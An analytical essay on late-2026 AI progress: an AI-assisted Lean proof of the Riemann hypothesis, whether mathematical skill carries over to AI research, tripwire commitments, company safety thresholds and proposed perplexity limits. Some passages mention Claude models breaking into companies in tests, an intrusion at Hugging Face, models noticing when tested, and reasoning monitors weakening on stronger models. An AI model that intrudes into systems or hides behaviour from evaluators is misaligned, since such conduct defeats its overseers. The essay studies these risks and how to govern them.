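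The objection about judgement has held up best. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to train a larger model. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. If choosing the right question stays slow, the bottleneck formula applies and the overall speed-up is limited.

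Even a limited speed-up could be enough to cause trouble. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two or three times faster, even if that doesn't lead to further acceleration. At that pace, a milestone that used to come eighteen months before a danger would come six to nine months before it, but testers would still need three months to confirm the result and a safeguard would still take a year to build.

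## Was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a warning sign?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. He wrote that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper. Alpöge released the proof only as code in Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check every step.

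The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. Around a number x, about one number in ln(x) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the simplest version of the hypothesis. If each number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, adding up the chances would predict how many primes there are up to n. The hypothesis says that this prediction is never wrong by much more than √n. Up to a million, the prediction is about 78,630 and the true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130, while √n is 1,000. Riemann wrote about the zeta function, a formula that encodes the primes. He proposed that all its zeros (the inputs that make it equal zero) lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

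The proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean code, so nobody could check it by reading it. It might have proved something subtly different from the hypothesis, or Claude might have exploited a bug in Lean, where earlier bugs had let people prove that 0 = 1. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), ruled out both within a day. They used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. They also ran the proof through several separately written checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

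*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes another full check, which found no errors. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a shorter version that also passed. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

### Six months of results that forecasters missed

According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), no language model had solved a well-known open problem until May 2026. That month, OpenAI announced that a model had settled an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

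In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. This was one of the seven Millennium problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, October 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

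Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis progressed quickly. In August a team at Anthropic asked it to "take a real stab" at the problem. Scientific American reported that it soon gave up, though it raised the share of zeros known to lie on Riemann's line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The October manuscripts included a proof that every zero lies within 3/8 of the line, down from the previous limit of 1/2. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked that proof. Aaronson thinks it already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory. The full proof came about six weeks later.

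Hardly anybody expected it so soon.

| Who | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting site, in July 2026 | 2040s |
| Metaculus, days before the proof | 2035 |
| Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, in October | Perhaps 2050 |
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 10% chance of another Millennium problem falling by the end of 2026 |
| Claude | 0.05% chance within a 40-day window |

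In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. He also reports that Claude, reviewing its own forecast, realised it should have wondered whether someone was asking because the proof already existed. The superforecasters did best, since things with a 10% chance happen often.

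P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Within about a week, traders on a prediction market raised the implied chance of an answer before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low and the jump was an overreaction.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky, who had taken AlphaGo as a warning in 2016, thought the proof was a much clearer one. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He wrote that after earlier results it was reasonable to ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He thought this excuse no longer worked because people had chosen this problem beforehand.

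He expected the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Developers can test whether one AI model is better than another, so he expected the methods to work for improving AI too.

Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the uranium isn't an immediate threat, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is. This reasoning works for uranium because enrichment is a single scale and the same centrifuges can enrich the material further. The disagreement is about whether theorem proving and AI research also lie on a single scale, so the comparison illustrates his argument but doesn't support it.

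### Who had named the hypothesis in advance?

The Riemann hypothesis has a long history in writing about AI risk, but mostly as a goal given to an AI in a thought experiment rather than as a warning sign. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. The idea may come from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Yudkowsky discussed it in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and Bostrom used a version in *Superintelligence* in 2014.

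In these stories, people give an AI the goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis. The writers needed a request that sounds harmless but might use up any amount of computing power, and calculating digits of pi would have suited Bostrom's purpose about as well. The AI in the story is already powerful enough to take apart planets before it finishes the proof, so the scenario doesn't imply that an AI able to prove the hypothesis must be dangerous.

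People who named the hypothesis as an *indicator* are harder to find, but at least two did so in 2024. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland as saying that an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of anyone's problems. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) reproduces a post in which Yudkowsky called solving it a dangerous threshold.

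Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had meant to add a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander, but found that he had misremembered its example, which was P versus NP rather than the Riemann hypothesis. Neither Etzioni nor Cremer and Whittlestone included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis among their "canaries", or warning signs, and it wasn't one of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers.

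So there is good evidence that people had named the hypothesis as a warning sign about two years earlier, but not that they had done so for three decades. Sutherland's remark also left out information that a useful warning needs, such as how likely the proof would be if AI were not dangerous.

This counts against Yudkowsky's history more than against his point about easy problems. To rule out that AI merely picked problems that suited it, we need a list that somebody made without knowing what AI would be good at. The Clay Institute's list from 2000 is one, and AI solved two of its seven problems in less than eleven weeks. djbinder's ranking is another, because it orders problems by how often papers mention them. Some of those 32 problems may have suited AI unusually well, but it is hard to believe that a third of the most-discussed problems in mathematics were easy without anyone noticing.

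Others have suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was easier to prove than anyone thought. They may be partly right. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had written a 900-page draft of a different proof and shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. By Masullo's account the draft is far from ready, but if it holds up, one determined person could have solved the problem in 2026. Häggström quotes a reply from Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, who accepts that the hypothesis may have been easier than expected but says people should then worry that much more efficient AI algorithms are also easier to find than expected.

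### Did Claude find a shortcut, as Deep Blue did?

People learned little about AI from Deep Blue's win at chess because the machine won mainly by searching fast. A 17-million-line proof might look like the same sort of brute force.

Alpöge's account suggests otherwise. Mathematicians proved a counterpart of the hypothesis for finite number systems around 1940. A later method, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on functions that equal zero many times over at the same points, but this repetition has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge had found a simpler setting in which he could combine two different ideas, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for primes. Claude then suggested imitating the repetition with a chain of operations called theta lifts, using √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this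 suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

This sounds like a bold idea, although Alpöge works for the company that made Claude and few others have yet followed the argument in detail. The 76,000-line version also suggests that most of the original's length came from clumsiness. An expert chose the approach and steered Claude to the right place to start, so the account does not show Claude working alone.

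More importantly, Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and answer questions about viruses, and in July's tests they broke into companies. The model that proved the hypothesis hasn't been released, so outsiders can't yet test what else it does well.

Mathematics also has wider uses than chess. Physicists, engineers and computer scientists all use it, and AI researchers use it to design training methods, whereas a brilliant chess move is useful only to chess players. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to understanding the structure of the atom before anyone had nuclear power. He admits that this theorem won't change many people's lives. Long before the hypothesis was proved, mathematicians had used it as an assumption in proving hundreds of other results. The skill that produced the proof is much more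 useful in the real world than the theorem is.

### Does it matter that nobody understands the proof?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from, so Alpöge's code doesn't qualify. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes an interview in which Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, but it rests on thirteen statements he hasn't yet proved in ordinary mathematical language.

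Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had raised a related complaint in September, in a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems but said that AI companies' race to solve them was harming mathematics. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. For example, many people wrote the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, which is thousands of pages long, and no individual can fully absorb it.

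This dispute about what mathematics is for is important, but it has little bearing on how dangerous AI is. A working cyberattack designed by an AI would be no less dangerous if the design were too long to read. Unreadable results may even be a bad sign. People can trust this proof without following it because Lean can check it, but there is no equivalent tool for checking a new AI training method or a plan for keeping AI under control.

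A colleague of Häggström's offered a different reason not to worry, that AI isn't creative because it has never come up with a *question* as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, objects that a question takes years to become that famous, whereas AI has been capable of independent mathematical research for less than a year. He is right that the test is unfair, but current models do seem weak at choosing questions, judging by their near-chance scores on TASTE, the test of judging research proposals.

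### Does skill at proofs extend to AI research?

Williams raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. AI might then solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding.

That would be good evidence against Bostrom's kind of superintelligence. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and coding. An AI that handled weddings badly could still be very good at making better AI. Williams acknowledges that proving the hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation used to improve AI models. Häggström goes further, and thinks mathematical ability has so much in common with AI research that the best systems may be able to set off runaway self-improvement within months.

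The answer depends heavily on what counts as definitely testable. Lean is about as good a test as exists. The full set of checks on the short version of the proof took five hours and left no real doubt. The original proof depends on about 1.5 million declarations, such as definitions and small theorems, which a computer can check individually. A model that writes a bad step can find out almost immediately which one it was.

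Testing a new training method is slower and less certain than checking a proof in Lean. Researchers usually try the method on a small model first, but some methods that help small models do nothing for large ones. A full-sized training run can take months and cost a lot of money, and a higher score may only mean that the model has got better at the benchmark. AI researchers have no test as hard to fool as Lean, and even with Lean, the communities had to make sure that the code couldn't interfere with its own checking.

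Some parts of AI research are much closer to Lean. Researchers can easily measure whether a program runs faster on a given chip, and METR has found that models already match or beat skilled people at most of the coding and optimisation tasks it tries. So Yudkowsky's claim is probably right for those parts, but doubtful for decisions such as which direction to pursue or whether a large training run is worth the money. If those decisions stay slow, they limit how much the other parts can speed up AI research as a whole.

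### Snider's case that the proof is good news

Snider agrees that powerful AI is coming soon, but he doesn't agree that the proof makes disaster more likely. In his view, AI has become superhuman at research before it can act with broad autonomy in the world, which is lucky because it gives people a chance to use AI to work out how to control later, more dangerous AI.

He also thinks Claude behaved well. It kept working for weeks with little supervision, and he doubts that Alpöge would have noticed if it had claimed that the hypothesis was too hard. It also didn't break into Harvard's mathematics department to look for somebody else's solution.

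That last point is weaker than it sounds, since Snider knows only that nothing of the kind made the news. The order of events is also less clear than he suggests, because the intrusions Anthropic found in July had already involved hours of unguided work. One commenter asked Snider how research differs from broad autonomy, apart from not needing a robot.

Another commenter replied that the proof is excellent news if making AI reliably safe is about as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis, but that if it is far harder, or impossible, people have gained little except a superb assistant for building more powerful AI.

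Snider's argument also requires mathematical skill to carry over to a wider range of tasks than Yudkowsky's does. Yudkowsky's requires AI to improve only at tasks with a reliable test. Much capability research has such tests, but safety research often lacks them. For example, no test can show whether a model would stay honest once it could get away with lying. The safety problems in Anthropic's August study were an exception, because they came with scores. If the skill extends only to tasks with good tests, capability research probably gains more than safety research.

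### What mathematicians have said about the danger

Many mathematicians were worried before November. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to ask its president to declare an AI "emergency" (Green, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, 2026). Green writes that nobody can dismiss their concern as company hype, because mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing. In *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (2026), Luckhurst wonders whether the conference the signatories got is what they had in mind.

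Immediately after receiving a Fields Medal this summer, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed, and he was very worried that AI could kill everyone. He later set up an institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. Timothy Gowers, an earlier medallist, joined its advisory panel, though he was less worried than Tsimerman.

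In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains how his view changed. In January 2025 his main argument was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us. He now thinks his old arguments are the sort that make informed people roll their eyes. Until recently he had worried more about climate change. By October he thought people should take the risk of extinction seriously, though he was far too uncertain to argue for any particular estimate. He gives several reasons, including Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the intrusion at Hugging Face. Snider names him among those who took November's proof as a bad sign.

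Mathematicians are very well placed to judge how hard these problems were and how suddenly AI began solving them. They know much less about whether the same skill will extend to AI research, and they have no training in predicting how an AI would behave if it did. The 42 signatures are also not independent evidence, because the signatories were all reacting to the same few months of results.

### How much should the proof change anyone's mind?

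The proof's date was very surprising, but surprise alone doesn't make a milestone a good warning. Suppose that on 19 November someone thought there was a 30% chance that AI's mathematical skill would soon carry over to AI research. They might have given the proof a 15% chance of arriving by the end of the year if the skill would carry over, and a 10% chance if it wouldn't. The proof should then raise their estimate of carry-over from 30% to 39%.

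The estimate rises only modestly because AI is superb at mathematics in both cases. Before the proof, it had already solved Navier–Stokes and made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who raised their estimate a lot in November had probably paid too little attention to those results in October. The proof is very strong evidence that AI can do extraordinary things where a reliable test exists, but only indirect evidence about what it can do elsewhere.

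If the skill does carry over, the most worrying fact is how little time passed between Claude's failure in August and its success in November. An AI company might find that its models can't replace its best researchers, then find a few months later that they can. A safeguard that takes a year to build would then come too late unless someone had started on it while the models were still failing. Failed attempts would also be less reassuring than they look. The August attempt was brief, and people could have taken its failure as a sign that an AI proof of the hypothesis was years away.

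If the skill doesn't carry over, mathematics has still changed permanently, and some technical parts of AI research will speed up. But the proof would be a poor reason to expect AI to escape human control soon. Companies would still be using models that break into real systems, but that was already a reason for concern before November.

The best thing to watch over the next year is how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed standard. Researchers reduce this amount every year by finding better methods. If AI can do for training methods what it did for the Riemann hypothesis, the amount should fall much faster in 2027 than before, perhaps to a thirtieth in a year if it usually falls to a third. Researchers can test whether a new method needs less computing power, so finding one is the kind of task on which Yudkowsky expects AI to excel. If the amount is still falling at the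 old rate in November 2027, after companies have had models this good at mathematics for a year, that will be strong evidence against his argument.

The companies know these figures but keep most of them secret, so an outside organisation would need access like METR's at Anthropic. It would also have to separate AI's contribution from the effect of hiring more people and buying more chips for experiments. Even a clear answer would not show whether AI could do tasks like planning Williams's wedding, because a model could make training thirty times cheaper and still be bad at everything that has no reliable test.

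## Can milestones be turned into agreed limits on AI development?

Nobody had agreed in advance what companies should do if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, so people started to argue about it only after the proof appeared. An if-then commitment settles the response beforehand. A developer or government promises to have safeguard Y in place if a model has ability X, and to hold the model back until the safeguard is ready. For example, a company might promise that if a model can walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, ordinary customers won't be able to get that help easily.

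People who disagree about when AI will gain capability X can still accept the same promise, that if a model has X, safeguard Y must be in place. Someone who thinks X is decades away expects the promise to require nothing for a long time, while someone who thinks X will arrive next year wants Y built now. But keeping the promise requires a way to establish whether a model has X and the knowledge to build Y.

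### Karnofsky's tripwires

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls the ability in such a promise a tripwire. AI companies had already published some tripwires but explained little about how they chose them, so he proposed criteria. There must be a believable account of how the ability would lead to harm. There must also be a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Finally, the ability must be one that could arrive fairly soon, and it must be described clearly enough for someone to design a test for it.

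The safeguards must also be hard to put in place. A company should adopt a quick, cheap safeguard right away instead of waiting for a tripwire. Securing a model's weights against theft by a foreign government could take years of preparation, so it makes sense to plan that safeguard around a future ability.

AI-assisted fraud might not qualify. Early cases could lead banks to spend more on detection, partly using the same AI, before the losses became catastrophic. Karnofsky ended up with six tripwires:

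- advising a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- dramatically improving the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
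- automating AI research, or dramatically speeding it up

Less than two years later, AI had arguably reached the fifth, when Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. People still argue about the sixth, mainly because "dramatically" has no numerical definition.

To make such arguments easier to settle, Karnofsky suggests pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For the first tripwire, an amateur would try to use the model's help to complete a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to help a real attacker, because real conditions differ from those in a laboratory test. But no harder test would be available, so Karnofsky thinks the company should assume that the model may well have the ability.

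Limit evals are slow and expensive. The 2025 trial with 153 novices was fairly close to one, and the models it tested were out of date by the time the results appeared. Companies therefore need cheaper tests for everyday use. Good ones cover abilities a model would need before it could pass the limit eval.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, arranges tests in two stages. A company first compares its model's scores on ordinary benchmarks with those of leading models from early 2024. If the model scores too high, the company runs full tests for dangerous abilities. It repeats these every six months and whenever it trains a model with at least four times as much effective computing power. If it can't confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate, it stops developing more capable models.

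Six months now looks like a long gap between sets of tests, because at the current rate time horizons would roughly triple in that time.

### Should the threshold describe an ability or a risk?

A commitment based on AI capabilities doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, American aviation rules allow at most one failure per billion flight-hours that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly safely. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable.

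Risk thresholds directly address what people care about. They also let a company compare very different dangers, and they make it harder to decide after testing that whatever risk the product has is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and the company making the estimate would like it to be low.

Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model leads to a successful biological attack. If ten people a year would seriously attempt one with the model's help, the model can add at most 1 in 100,000 to each person's chance of success, or 1 in 10 million if a thousand people would attempt one. Nobody knows how many people would try, so the regulator could not confidently say whether a given model met the limit.

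Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those thresholds. They add that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide what risk is acceptable. Starting with acceptable risk is sensible, because a company that didn't would have no principled way to set its capability thresholds.

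### What the companies have written down

The table compares three companies' thresholds, using OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), and Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), which reports on tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower level | Meaningfully helps someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | Gives such a person meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
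| Biology, higher level | Functionally replaces the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process without people | None |
| Cyber | Reports its tests separately from its policy thresholds | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
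| AI research | Compares the model with its own researchers and tracks whether progress is speeding up | Acts like a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher; at the higher level, achieves a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Speeds up progress substantially compared with past rates, or fully automates a research team's work |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's wording for biology and cyber refers to expected harm, which makes it closer to a risk threshold. The companies agree most on biology.

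Whether AI has sped up AI research enough to reach a company's threshold could depend on how the threshold is worded. METR estimated a twofold acceleration at Anthropic. That would fall well short of OpenAI's higher level, which requires a fivefold speed-up, but it could easily count as "substantial" under Google DeepMind's wording.

Existing limits are mostly promises that companies made to themselves and can change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has sections on risk reports, a safety roadmap and industry-wide recommendations, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.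 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

A company may change a threshold for a good reason, such as learning that the old one was badly drawn. But outsiders have reason to be suspicious when the company's models are getting close to the threshold it changes. It would help if the company also published how its latest model did against the old version.

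The underlying problem is competition. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that carry on and build the dangerous model anyway. Laws can help, and GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks have already served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### How Anthropic applied its biology threshold

Anthropic calls its lower biology threshold CB-1 and its higher one CB-2. In September it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

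Crossing the lower threshold affected who can use the model and for what. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone but blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and it lets only approved organisations use Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the models released on 9 November.

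Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

His doubt is reasonable. Suppose testers could score how close a model is to the threshold, with the threshold at 100 and an alarm at 80. If each new model scores about five points more than the last, the alarm goes off several models before one crosses the threshold. But if a new model scores 105 when the last one scored 70, it sets off the alarm and crosses the threshold at the same time. Such jumps can happen, since Claude gave up on the Riemann hypothesis in August and helped prove it in November.

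CB-2 is also unusually hard to test. Nobody can safely ask a model to invent a new weapon and then build it to see whether it works, and few people have the expertise the model would replace.

The assessment of AI research was less clear. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was well below its human researchers and was speeding up progress in line with current trends. METR's outside testing was consistent with this. A month later METR estimated the twofold acceleration. Both findings could be right, because METR was comparing the company with an earlier period. But if the trend keeps getting steeper, a company's progress can keep speeding up indefinitely and still be "in line with current trends".

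### One general measure instead of a list

These thresholds cover only the dangers that somebody thought to list. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that companies also track a single general measure.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next token, such as a word or part of a word. Developers then use reinforcement learning and other methods to train it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pachocki thinks these later methods mostly draw on intelligence the model gained in pretraining, so he wants to measure how well the model predicts text.

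The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln *q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *q*(*xᵢ*) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score 0.

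The perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity, which is about 2.2 in this example. On average, the model's uncertainty is equivalent to choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. The Chinese news article *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据* (杨, 2026) lists the abilities he connects with each level. The middle column converts each figure into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

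| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to one long-standing mathematics problem after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to be transformative |

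Only ten percentage points separate the model behind the first ChatGPT from one that solves problems mathematicians had been stuck on for years. Pachocki expects another three or four points to bring more surprises, but he says he doesn't know what they will be and that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet.

Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3, had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2, and is lower still for a model that OpenAI hasn't released. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, worries that this pattern is partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it had little text that the models hadn't seen in training.

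Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, so loss is a poor warning sign for any specific danger. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is extrapolated from a few points on one company's curve, so it gives a reason to expect something new but very little help in deciding what to prepare for.

Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One advance that would help meet this condition is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, because he expects those monitors to work less well on stronger models. He also expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them.

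A general limit differs from the usual if-then commitment because nobody has to identify a dangerous ability first. It could stop a model whose most dangerous skill wasn't on anyone's list, but it could also stop a harmless model.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the essay the company's most important publication in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR also welcomed it and thought perplexity was a natural thing to limit. But Pachocki didn't propose a definite number for the first limit or say who would judge whether a company had crossed it.

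### Different companies cut up text differently

On the day the essay appeared, David Manheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that OpenAI and Anthropic divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token.

Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,500. One company's tokeniser, the program that cuts up text, produces 1,300 tokens, so its model scores 1,500 ÷ 1,300, or about 1.15 per token. The other company's tokeniser produces 2,000 tokens, so its model scores 0.75. If the limit barred scores below 0.80, the second company would already have broken it, while the first would appear to be years away from doing so.

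This is easy to fix by dividing the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokeniser, such as the number of characters. If the text has 6,000 characters, both models score 0.25 per character. Several OpenAI employees replied to Manheim that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment wasn't difficult. He agreed that the proposal allowed for the adjustment, but thought that people who want a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave their rivals to explain why the first version was unfair to them.

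The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve. The company changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the newer one splits text into fewer tokens. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its later models look worse at prediction than they were, and the change of tokeniser accounts for some of the flat stretch.

Even when the score is perfectly fair, the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) includes a proof of this. Suppose two models each make ten two-way choices. A cautious model gives 55% to the right option every time, so it is always right, and its loss is 0.60. A confident model gives 99% to the right option nine times and 5% once. It makes one mistake, but its loss is only 0.31. This matters less when the test uses millions of tokens from varied text, but small differences between models may reflect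 confidence more than ability.

Another difficulty, which Pachocki himself mentions, is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some text, such as a stranger's phone number, is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. If the lowest possible loss is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the avoidable error. If the lowest possible loss is 0.30, the same drop removes about an eighth. What the model can do might be very different in the two cases.

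### Gains made after pretraining

The most serious objection came from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who responded on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it would make a poor limit by itself because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

As evidence, he compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. The figures appear in two Chinese articles about his essay, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026).

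| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was clearly more capable. Similarly, loss barely changed across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models, while their ability score rose from 130 to 140.

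Independent figures from Epoch AI are consistent with Kaplan's claim. After reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the best score on Epoch's capability index rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning training.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve...* (Ivanov, 2026) tries to estimate how much a limit on loss would slow AI progress. It covers 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and corrects their loss for differences in tokenisers. Among models with the same loss, ability rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

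So about half the progress (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in pretraining. If this applied to the leading companies, freezing the loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially since companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

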